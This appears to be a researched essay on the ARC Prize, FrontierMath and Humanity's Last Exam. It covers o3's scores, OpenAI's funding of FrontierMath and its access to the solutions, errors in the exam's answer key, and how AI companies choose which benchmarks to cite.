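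The other main method was program synthesis, in which a computer looks for a short program that turns each example input into its output and then runs that program on the test grid. The 2020 winner did this by brute force, combining operations from a hand-written library. Such libraries typically contain 100 to 200 operations. With 150, there are about 3.4 million possible three-step sequences and about 500 million four-step ones, so the search soon runs out of time as programs get longer.

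A language model can make the search much shorter by proposing plausible programs. Shortly after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, had GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each puzzle and picked out the ones that worked on the examples. In about six days of work he got one of the year's best results, 50% on the public tasks. He scored 43% on the organisers' leaderboard for commercial models. He started because a colleague, who had heard about the puzzles from Patel, challenged him to beat the existing record with a language model.

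Chollet saw test-time training and brute-force search as opposite ends of one range. Test-time training draws on millions of learned patterns but combines them only shallowly, while brute-force search combines very few operations in long sequences. He expected the best solutions to lie in between. When ARC Prize combined a large number of low-compute Kaggle entries, they solved 81% of the private tasks, which suggests that different entries were solving different tasks and that most tasks could already be solved by at least one of them.

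The organisers also said they knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to work on ARC-AGI, and that several large corporate laboratories had told them about internal efforts. If so, the prize had met its first goal. However, the organisers named none of the companies and had an incentive to take an optimistic view.

### OpenAI's o3 and the question of credit

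On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, at an event where ARC Prize presented the model's scores alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. (OpenAI also reported a high score on FrontierMath that day.) ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for the 100 semi-private tasks:

| Setting | Score | Answers sampled per task | Cost per task | Total cost |
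|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 75.7% | 6 | $26 | $2,680 |
| Larger | 87.5% | 1,024 | $4,560 | $456,000 |

These costs are based on a price of $80 per million tokens, which ARC Prize adopted a year later. The first estimates were somewhat lower. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded $6,677 for the smaller setting on the 400 public tasks, or about $17 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. The larger setting passed the 85% mark but could not win the award, because it used far more computing power than the rules allowed and OpenAI had not published the model.

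In June Chollet had been "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and Knoop had expected the benchmark to last for years. Chollet now called o3 a genuine breakthrough, though not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, guided by a second model that judges them. That would be a form of program synthesis, with programs written in ordinary language. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Chollet took the result as proof that bigger models alone were not enough and that new ideas were needed.

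But this new idea came out of a closed laboratory and built directly on language models, both of which he had blamed for holding AGI back. That counts against the founders' account of why progress had slowed, even if one accepts their definition of intelligence.

The timing makes it unlikely that the prize produced the method behind o3. OpenAI's team had its turning point with reinforcement learning in 2023 and announced o1 in September 2024, after years of work on mathematics. Chollet noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 that his company was researching the same kind of search. In its analysis of o1, ARC Prize observed that the model's mathematics scores rose with extra computing power much as Greenblatt's puzzle scores had, but OpenAI had been developing its approach long before Greenblatt began.

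The prize had more influence on how OpenAI finished and presented the model. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set. Developers are free to do this, since the puzzles were published for training in 2019. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the 75.7% score came from general ability. In April 2025 OpenAI released a different version of o3, so the December score does not apply to the product customers could buy.

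OpenAI also chose the two settings for the test. At ARC Prize's prices, the larger setting would have cost a customer $456,000 on the semi-private tasks and $760,000 on the public ones. The total is about as much as the whole prize pool, though OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower. The company evidently thought an impressive ARC-AGI score was worth a great deal of computing power. This is good evidence that the prize had made a high score worth achieving publicly, but much weaker evidence that it made anything possible sooner.

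OpenAI's result also helped end ARC-AGI-1's usefulness as a benchmark. Models have since come close to perfect scores on it. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that solves one of these puzzles has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related puzzles, or has only produced the right grid once.

### The safety objection

Someone who thinks general AI could be dangerous has reason to object to a prize for reaching it sooner, because researchers need time to learn how to control such systems and governments need time to write rules for them. Another worry is that publishing the winning code would give the method to careless or malicious developers, and nobody could take it back.

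The founders did not answer this objection in their launch post. They argued that openness speeds progress because published work produces more new ideas, and that it helps small AI companies compete with large ones. They mentioned regulation only to complain that officials were considering "roadblocks" on the mistaken assumption that AGI was imminent, when nobody knew how to build it.

The founders do not argue in the launch post that outside scrutiny is worth more than the risk of wide access. A defender would have to show this to claim that open work is also safer because outsiders can study a published method and no single company controls it. The founders' own argument has a gap. If AGI is far away, as they believed in June 2024, speeding it up does little immediate harm, but a successful prize would bring it closer while leaving governments reassured that they could wait.

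Labenz was one of very few named critics to raise the safety question about the prize itself. The contest rewarded small, cheap programs, and he imagined one that could solve a puzzle with a cent's worth of computing power. Such a program would probably be too small to hold the understanding of human values that a large language model picks up from its training text, and he worried about what would happen if it could one day pursue open-ended goals. He compared this with an older thought experiment about a capable machine that pursues a simple aim without knowing when to stop. He hoped that a hybrid would win, with a language model supervising a more mechanical problem solver. His objection was to one kind of solution, and he praised Knoop for funding the contest.

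Among other critics, Mitchell disliked the addition of "AGI" to the benchmark's name, and Hackett was concerned about Goodhart's law. When people who worry about AI risk discussed Chollet's interview with Patel, they mostly debated whether larger language models would lead to AGI. The small size of the prize may also explain why so few objected. The prize pool was about $1 million, while investors had put $20 billion into AI companies the year before, according to the founders' figures.

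The founders' reassurance was harder to maintain by December, when Chollet, in his analysis of o3, advised readers to expect such abilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline". In January 2025 the prize became a non-profit foundation headed by Kamradt (McKay 2025, *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*). Altman had already expressed interest in working on its future benchmarks. The prize's aim stayed the same. ARC Prize Foundation's *A North Star for AGI* describes the organisation as "dedicated to accelerating the development" of AGI and calls its benchmarks "a driving force for AI research".

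## November 2024 to January 2025: FrontierMath, OpenAI's money and the dispute over access

Unlike ARC Prize, which wanted to speed AI up, Epoch AI stays neutral as an organisation on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and its staff disagree on the question, according to its *Funders*. It presented FrontierMath as a way to measure what AI can do. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 with a record score on the benchmark, and on the same day Epoch AI first acknowledged that OpenAI had supported the creation of FrontierMath. Over the next month the public learned that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

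### Problems that nobody can guess

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Scientific American reports that in September 2024 Epoch AI hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, to work on the project. More than 60 mathematicians took part, including professors and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI paid roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem.

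Besiroglu and colleagues wanted answers that a script can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. This ruled out problems that ask for a proof, although proofs make up much of mathematicians' work. Other mathematicians rated each problem's difficulty and checked it for errors, ambiguity and shortcuts that would let a solver reach the answer without understanding the mathematics.

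One of the samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* shows how this works. It uses a number called the order. Take a prime number such as 7 and multiply 2 by itself repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The remainders are 2, 4 and 1. They reach 1 at the third step, so the order of 2 is 3. For 3 the remainders are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so the order of 3 is 6. Other primes give other results:

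| Prime | Order of 2 | Order of 3 | Is the order of 2 larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | no |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | no |
| 11 | 10 | 5 | yes |
| 13 | 12 | 3 | yes |
| 17 | 8 | 16 | no |

The problem asks, roughly, for the share of all primes that belong in the "yes" rows. In the full statement, the solver calculates this share while ignoring any difference between the two orders that comes from prime factors above a chosen bound, then finds what the share approaches as the bound grows. The answer is that limit multiplied by a million and rounded down, which is 367,707, so the share is about 36.8%.

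Asking for six digits makes the answer hard to guess. A program could compute both orders for the first 50 million primes and count. If primes behave like random draws, the share it finds has a standard error of √(0.368 × 0.632/50,000,000), or about 0.00007. Multiplied by a million, the result would typically be off by about 70. The program would get the first three digits but almost never all six, and a near miss scores zero. A solver needs an exact formula for the share, which takes number theory to find.

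Review did not catch every mistake. When Epoch AI had a random subsample of problems reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In June 2026 it corrected 135 of the 350 problems it then had and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The published statement of the sample problem on orders contained a wrong formula, which a reader reported about four months after publication. Another public sample problem also had an error in its statement, and several models had correctly solved the problem as written, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A model gets no credit for that if the answer key is for the intended problem, so such mistakes make models look weaker than they are.

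Epoch AI sorted the first 300 problems into three tiers, which it now describes as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. About a quarter of the problems were at olympiad level, half were of medium difficulty and a quarter might take a specialist weeks to solve, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, an online essay from January 2025.

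The best-known comments on FrontierMath's difficulty are about its research-level problems. Terence Tao thought that, without a specialist in the field, the only way to solve them in the near term would be for a graduate student in a related area to work with an AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers, like Tao a Fields Medalist, said the ones he saw looked like things he had "no idea how to solve". Epoch AI tested six leading models before the launch, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the whole set.

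### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%

OpenAI announced that o3 scored 25.2%, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The version OpenAI used had 180 problems, so o3 solved about 45. OpenAI did not say how many of these came from each tier, and readers who remembered Tao's comment could easily assume that o3 had solved a quarter of the research-level problems.

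Glazer said on X that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers but probably still struggled with the hardest ones. Of the problems that Epoch AI had seen models solve, about 40% came from the first and easiest tier, 50% from the second and 10% from the third. If o3's 45 successes followed that pattern, and the 180 problems were split 25%, 50% and 25% across the tiers, o3 solved about 40% of the easiest problems, 25% of the middle ones and 10% of the hardest. That was still a large advance on earlier models, which had solved almost none.

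OpenAI had run and scored the December test itself. Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3 to customers, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). Crouse points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease model on 180 problems, while Epoch AI tested the public model on 290.

Chance cannot account for the 15-point gap. The standard error is about 3.2 points for the first score and 1.8 for the second, so the gap is about four standard errors of the difference. The problems that Epoch AI added after November probably explain only part of it. Even if o3 had failed all of them and kept its 45 or so right answers, it would have scored about 15%.

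The rest probably came from the model and the test conditions. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs and suggested that the company might have used a better harness (the software around the model) or more computing power. Epoch AI's own limit was also tight, probably about 100,000 tokens per problem for o3. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to a million, because newer models kept running out.

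The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems with a Python tool, whereas Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer, who had seen the reasoning from the high-scoring run, described it as extremely long and was fairly sure that customers could not get that performance from the model. The December score for o3 may therefore have been accurate for an expensive set-up inside OpenAI but a poor guide to what people outside the company could use.

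None of this settled whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Glazer believed it had not, but he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had never seen. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes his promise that this test "will be airtight". Epoch AI seems never to have published the result. The best indirect evidence comes from a later model, GPT-5 Pro, on the harder fourth tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight problems, five of which were among the 20 whose solutions OpenAI did not have. A model that had memorised solutions would have done better on the other 28.

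### The agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and owns them, which Epoch AI described as typical of commissioned work. OpenAI can see the statements and solutions of 250 problems. For the other 50, which Epoch AI selected at random as a held-out set, OpenAI receives only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the whole benchmark and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and solutions to anyone else. A competitor such as Google could therefore learn its score from Epoch AI but could not run the test itself without that permission.

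Epoch AI had not finished the held-out set when OpenAI scored o3 in December 2024, so OpenAI had the solution to every problem in that test. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI could see much of the data "with the exception of" a set that allowed independent checks. His wording suggested that this set already existed, but Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it. The formal statement later that month also described it as unfinished.

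Besiroglu also disclosed a spoken agreement that OpenAI would not use the material to train models. Several readers urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help, because outsiders could not check it and developers sometimes train on test material without noticing. Epoch AI did not mention the spoken agreement in its formal statement.

A company barred from training on a benchmark can still hill-climb on it by scoring many versions of a model and keeping the best one. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". Meyer (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but the company had not replied by the time he published *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

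The dates make McAleese's denial plausible. The version of FrontierMath that OpenAI used for o3 is dated 26 November 2024, only 24 days before the company announced the model. The version Epoch AI used for its launch tests is dated 22 October. OpenAI may have received some problems earlier, but it had little time to base decisions about o3 on them. His denial did not cover any later model.

Epoch AI gave two accounts of what it could tell contributors. Besiroglu first wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the work or that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch AI later said in its formal statement that nothing in the agreement had stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring them.

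Both accounts could be true, because the contract may have allowed Epoch AI to mention "an AI company" but not to name OpenAI or describe its access. Besiroglu did say that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians about funding from a laboratory without naming it. But in the first account, the contract was to blame for keeping contributors uninformed. In the second, Epoch AI was to blame, because it could have told all of them that the sponsor was an AI company, the most important fact about it, but did not. Even then, contributors would not have known about the access to solutions, which later troubled some of them most.

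Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI publicly before it launched the benchmark in November. It received permission shortly before the o3 announcement and updated its paper only hours before OpenAI's presentation. The four earlier versions did not mention the company. In the new version, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

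### One score per release, or hundreds

Some critics suspected that OpenAI had inflated o3's score. Critics who worried about dangerous AI thought that even if the score was accurate, access to FrontierMath could help OpenAI build better models sooner.

Their argument starts from hill-climbing, which needs a test that still separates useful changes from useless ones. Since o1 had nearly mastered MATH by September 2024, OpenAI needed harder problems. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* did not object to a private benchmark that Epoch AI ran only on new releases, but thought that a company that could run it at will could plausibly build better systems faster.

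When outsiders score only finished models, the results come too late to guide those models' development, whereas a company with its own copy of the test could run it hundreds of times before a release. Critics thought most of the gain would come from this repeated testing, especially of small models with new designs. They also argued that good hard tests are scarcer than training data, so a new one is more useful to a laboratory than its few hundred problems suggest.

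On this view, leaving the problems unpublished keeps the score meaningful but does not stop a company that already has them from using the score to guide its development work. Publication would be worse, because every laboratory could then do the same. This conflicts with another complaint from January 2025, that OpenAI had an unfair advantage over its competitors. Epoch AI could have removed the advantage by giving every laboratory the problems, but people worried about faster progress would have objected to that even more. Only a benchmark that Epoch AI kept to itself would have met both objections.

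The essay describes a more specific use, which it presents as speculation. OpenAI could have used FrontierMath to test a verifier trained to judge the steps in a model's reasoning. Such a test needs hard problems with known solutions, which FrontierMath has, and it would not break a promise not to train on the benchmark.

FrontierMath has few problems, which weakens the argument about small trial models. The best ordinary models of 2024 solved under 2% of the problems, and a small one would do worse. If it solves 1% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI holds, a change would have to raise its success rate about fourfold before developers could tell the improvement from luck. Dropping the problems that the model always fails would save computing power but would not reduce the noise, because those problems add nothing to the score before or after the change.

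The argument is stronger for large reasoning models that already solve about a quarter of the problems. Two versions of such a model would have to differ by about 7.6 percentage points, or 19 of the 250 problems, for the gap to be statistically significant. Decisions made late in a model's development can have much larger effects. On the AIME contest, for instance, o1 gained 19 points when OpenAI let it make 1,000 attempts at each problem and picked the most promising. FrontierMath could help developers choose between methods of this kind, or decide how long a model should think before it answers.

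Running the benchmark many times is also practical. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* draws on 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 OpenAI product. OpenAI carried out the runs and Epoch AI graded them. These repeated tests of a single product show that OpenAI was willing to spend the compute on many runs, but not that it used the benchmark to make decisions during development.

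### Could OpenAI have used other problems?

One commenter on the essay *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* replied that OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training problems as a test, or hired mathematicians to write harder ones, which might have taken "a bit more time". If so, FrontierMath would have saved the company very little.

The essay's author did not think problems from the training set would work as well, because developers can never be sure that a model hasn't met a similar problem during training. Unpublished research-level problems reduce that risk. But the author conceded that hiring mathematicians itself would not have taken OpenAI much longer, provided they were as willing to work for OpenAI as for Epoch AI.

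Epoch AI hired Glazer in September 2024, and the version with all 300 problems is dated 28 February 2025, so the main work took about six months. At $300 to $1,000 each, the problems would cost roughly $90,000 to $300,000, plus salaries and review. OpenAI's test of o3 on ARC-AGI had used computing power worth more than that at customer prices, so money would not have held OpenAI back.

OpenAI therefore got a test of this kind at most about six months sooner than it otherwise would have. The effect on AI progress must be much smaller, because the company could have kept using other tests in the meantime and a 300-problem benchmark can guide only some of its decisions. The six-month estimate could be too low if mathematicians would have refused to work for OpenAI directly, or if the company would not have thought of such a project without Epoch AI's proposal. The second is not very likely,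 since members of the o1 team were already looking for harder evaluations that autumn.

It remains unclear why OpenAI wanted the solutions if it only needed a credible public score. One innocent reason may be that it could then test an unreleased model without giving anyone outside the company access to it. The reader who thought OpenAI could have hired mathematicians suggested another reason, that a run that makes full use of a model can be too expensive for a small non-profit. In either case, OpenAI would have to run the test itself, and could then also use it in development. Critics wanted Epoch AI to obtain a promise that OpenAI would not do so, but the terms Epoch AI has published include no such promise.

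### The contributors and the apology

The complaints became public in January 2025, when a contractor who had worked for Epoch AI wrote online that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or write them in online editors. According to The Decoder, most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

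Carina Hong, then a PhD student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote on X that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access to it, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had. Six is a small share of more than 60 contributors, and people who felt misled may have been more likely to talk to her. Her account still suggests that Epoch AI recruited some mathematicians who might have declined if OpenAI had approached them under its own name.

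Another contributor, a mathematician, had guessed that OpenAI was the sponsor. In a comment under the essay *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, they said that the project had obviously had an industry sponsor from the beginning and that OpenAI was the natural candidate. They thought the work had a worse balance between safety and capabilities than their other research, and had drafted but never sent an email withdrawing from it. They later thought staying had been right, because they had learned from working on something with a direct impact, even if it was unclear whether that impact was good or bad.

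Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the claims made for language models, attacked OpenAI more than Epoch AI. He told Fortune that the company had presented o3 to make it look closer to artificial general intelligence than it was. Meyer reports that Marcus wanted OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch AI and say whether it had trained on the problems directly or indirectly.

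Besiroglu apologised within days. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with people, above all the mathematicians, who "deserved to know who might have access to their work." In its formal statement, Epoch AI said it was contacting contributors individually. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such arrangements publicly from the start.

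Epoch AI appears to have kept its promise of disclosure. It now lists its contracts with AI companies, including OpenAI, though not the amounts they paid, and it discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on its benchmark pages. It has also changed some of the terms. For the fourth tier, which OpenAI also commissioned, Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI the solutions to 20 of the 48 private problems, a much larger share than the 50 of 300 in the original set. Epoch AI alone owns *Open Problems*, a later collection of unsolved problems. It sells access to the programs that check solutions to anyone, though OpenAI was the only buyer when the collection was published.

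The original arrangement is still in place. In November 2026 OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI.

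## September 2024 to late 2026: Humanity's Last Exam and the pull of launch tables

In January 2025, while Epoch AI was still explaining its agreement with OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam. They published most of the questions with the answers, so companies could run the exam without anyone's permission. Of the three benchmarks, it soon became the one companies cited most often when they launched a model.

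### Questions that the models had to fail

Dan Hendrycks has said that the idea for Humanity's Last Exam came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought that existing tests such as MMLU were too easy. Only Hendrycks's account of the conversation is public, but the complaint was fair, since leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, which Hendrycks had helped write. Musk also had a stake through his AI company xAI, which Hendrycks advised on safety. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the organisers had first called the test "Humanity's Last Stand" but dropped the name as too dramatic.

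IntuitionLabs, a software company with a blog on AI, dates the launch of Humanity's Last Exam to September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1. The organisers asked specialists around the world for their hardest questions and offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question made it into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper, which was the only reward for most contributors. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions took part.

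Contributors had to write questions with one short, definite answer that a search engine would not turn up. In a sample ecology question, the solver must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. The organisers refused questions about weapons of mass destruction, questions about ethics, and anything that called for a proof or an essay.

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images, for questions without an image. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, because it might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to change the question, for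 example by adding answer choices.

The roughly 13,000 questions that passed the model screening then went to reviewers with graduate degrees, many of them from Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI hires people to write and check training data. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, and its writer could revise it. In the second, the organisers and selected reviewers chose the final set. Scale AI said the first release had 3,000 questions. The organisers then paid readers to report serious errors, removed questions that a model could answer with a quick web search, and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

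### Wrong answers in the key

Reviewers did not have to check a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. It usually would for graduate-level questions, so the exam relied heavily on contributors being right. The rule that models must fail each question made this riskier, because a model's answer will almost always be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

If, hypothetically, 3% of the 70,000 attempts came with a wrong answer, nearly all of those 2,100 would count as questions that models cannot solve, because a model would rarely make the same mistake as the contributor. They would then make up about 16% of the 13,000 that went to human review. A small share of mistakes among the submissions can therefore become a large share of the questions that reach human review.

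FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, tested its agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions and noticed errors in the answer key. In July 2025 it published an estimate that about 30% of the answers in those subjects were wrong. FutureHouse had a reason to look for faults because its agent was losing marks, but the exam's builders largely confirmed the problem. They asked experts to review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and the experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of them.

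Much of the gap between the two figures comes from how each side counted. The exam's builders used several reviewers per question and let its writer reply. When they counted every question to which even one expert objected, as FutureHouse's method roughly did, their own figure rose from 18% to 25%. Phan and colleagues say that reviewers sometimes missed a decades-old paper that settled the question, and that some answers come from a contributor's own unpublished experiments. Relying on unpublished experiments is a weak defence of an exam whose answers are supposed to be easy to verify, because outside specialists who cannot confirm an answer cannot tell whether a model that gives a different one is wrong.

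For the exam as a whole, the builders audited a sample of 300 questions, removed or revised other questions with the same kinds of fault, and then audited a fresh sample of 300. Experts in the second audit disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. The standard error is about 2 points, so the true share is probably between 11% and 20%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score about 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with that level of disagreement.

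These errors lower the highest score that an honest model can reach. If 15% of the answers are wrong, a model that knows everything and never reproduces the mistakes would score about 85%. Measured gains also shrink, since a model that solves ten more of every hundred sound questions gains only 8.5 points. Comparisons between two models suffer less, because both lose marks on the same questions.

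A laboratory that trained a model on the exam's answers, or on similar questions written and checked in the same way, would have a worse problem. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards strengthens whatever matches the key, so where the key is wrong, the model would be rewarded for the mistake and not for the correct answer. These errors can help reveal whether a model has seen the answers, since one that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the key probably has. A score well above 85% on the original exam would therefore be a reason for suspicion.

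### Which tests companies cite

When a company releases a model, it publishes a table or charts comparing it with earlier models and competitors' models. The table below covers eleven announcements from the first fourteen months after the exam's release. "Headline" means the company put the score in the main text of its announcement or at the top of its table, and "listed" means the score appeared elsewhere.

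| Date | Announcement | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | – | listed | – |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | headline | – | – |
| March 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | headline | – | – |
| May 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | – | – | – |
| July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | headline | – | listed (version 2) |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | listed | listed | – |
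| November 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | headline | – | headline (version 2) |
| November 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | listed (version 2) |
| December 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 | listed | headline | headline (versions 1 and 2) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | headline | – | listed (version 2) |
| February 2026 | Google Gemini 3 Deep Think | headline | – | headline (version 2) |

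Humanity's Last Exam appears in eight of the eleven announcements, ARC-AGI in six, and FrontierMath in three, all from OpenAI. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, while a competitor that wanted a score for its launch had to rely on Epoch AI to produce one in time. Anyone could run Humanity's Last Exam overnight.

Public questions also make a company's claims easier to check. Google reported 18.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a leaderboard dated 10 April, shows a top score of 18.81%, about twice the next best. By contrast, the score OpenAI reported for o3 on FrontierMath in December 2024 was two and a half times what Epoch AI later measured on the released model.

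However, a company can still choose the conditions of the test. In July 2025 xAI announced that Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model at once, was the first to pass 50% on the exam. That score, 50.7%, was for the questions without images, with tools such as web search. On the whole exam the same system scored about 44%, and an ordinary Grok 4 without tools scored about 25%. All three figures were accurate, but the highest was about twice the score of the model most customers used, which a reader who saw only that figure would not have known. Web search also raises a doubt that the exam's builders could not remove, because the questions and answers are online and a model might find them.

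Anthropic cited none of the three tests when it launched Claude Opus 4, then cited ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025 and two of the three in February 2026. It seems to have been following a custom that its competitors had established. By late 2025, a model without a score on at least one of these tests would have been missing from comparisons that customers and journalists expected to see. The tests were also prominent outside the companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, has separate sections on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 in its chapter on technical performance.

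### Names, low scores and finishing lines

Despite the exam's name, Phan and colleagues say it is far from the last benchmark for AI. They describe it as the final academic benchmark "of its kind", meaning the last broad exam with short, checkable answers. They also state that a high score would not by itself suggest artificial general intelligence (AGI). Live Science nevertheless wrote in a headline that a high score "might point to the first signs of AGI", and put the experts' warning against that reading in the line below.

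ARC-AGI gets the same association by having the goal in its name, which was Mitchell's complaint about it. FrontierMath has a much more modest name. Differences in access explain which of these tests companies cite at least as well as the names do. GPQA's name means nothing to the public, and the best models were close to saturating it by late 2025, yet Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept it in their tables. A dramatic name probably earns a test more headlines but has little effect on whether engineers include it.

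All three tests began with scores close to zero, and Humanity's Last Exam did so because its organisers removed questions that existing models could answer, which exaggerated later gains. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, can each answer 20 of 100 submitted questions, with 10 in common. If the organisers remove every question A can answer, A scores zero on the remaining 80, while B still solves 10, or 12.5%. B looks far better than A only because the organisers used A to select the questions.

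The models that the organisers used as a filter were in A's position, and every later model is in B's. The real effect was weaker than in the example because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another attempt, which is why o1 scored 8.0% on an exam made of questions it had failed. But the first new models to take the exam were bound to score somewhat higher than the old ones even if they were no more capable, so a company that launched a model in early 2025 could expect to report a record. Epoch AI did not build FrontierMath this way, and the low scores on it at launch came from the difficulty of the problems.

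Riemer and Peter (2026), of the University of Sydney, describe the exam as a collection designed to probe what today's AI systems cannot do. Such a test makes news at release because AI systems fail it, and again with each later model because the new scores show how fast they are catching up. Nature published the paper on the exam in January 2026, a year after the exam's release, which set off a new round of coverage.

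A company has something more definite to announce when its model passes a set threshold than when it sets a record. o3's score of 87.5% was significant because it passed ARC Prize's 85% threshold, although the model was not eligible for the prize money. Humanity's Last Exam has no official threshold, but Phan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models might plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Six months after that paper, xAI claimed to have passed 50%.

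A harder tier or version of a benchmark gives companies a new low score to improve on when scores on the old test are running out of room to rise. As scores on FrontierMath's first three tiers rose, Epoch AI added a fourth, on which models again did very badly. In December 2025 OpenAI reported GPT-5.2's scores on Tiers 1 to 3 and on Tier 4 as separate lines at the top of its announcement. The new versions of ARC-AGI serve the same purpose. Humanity's Last Exam had no harder version or tier until September 2026.

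### Evidence about reporting and evidence about research

A launch table is good evidence of what a company wants to be judged on, but not of what its researchers did in the preceding months, because the company compiles it after the model is finished and the scores are known.

OpenAI's quick use of the exam illustrates this. Ten days after the exam's release, OpenAI launched deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, and led its list of results with a score of 26.6% on the exam. OpenAI must have built the system before the finished exam was public, so it was using the exam to make an existing product look good.

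Companies also choose and order the tests in their announcements according to their results. Anthropic first cited ARC-AGI-2 when Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on it than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had launched a week earlier. OpenAI put FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, on which GPT-5.2 set records, at the top of the model's announcement. It left Humanity's Last Exam for the appendix, and GPT-5.2's score on that test without tools was slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's. Companies that choose tests this way will appear to be making progress on whatever the public is watching, whether or not anybody there worked towards it.

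The exam's early results show how scores can rise without anyone aiming at the exam. Phan and colleagues give the scores of GPT-4o and o3-mini by subject, for questions without images:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.3% | 18.6% |
| Physics | 1.5% | 15.3% |
| Biology and medicine | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Chemistry | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Computer science and AI | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| Humanities | 2.6% | 5.2% |

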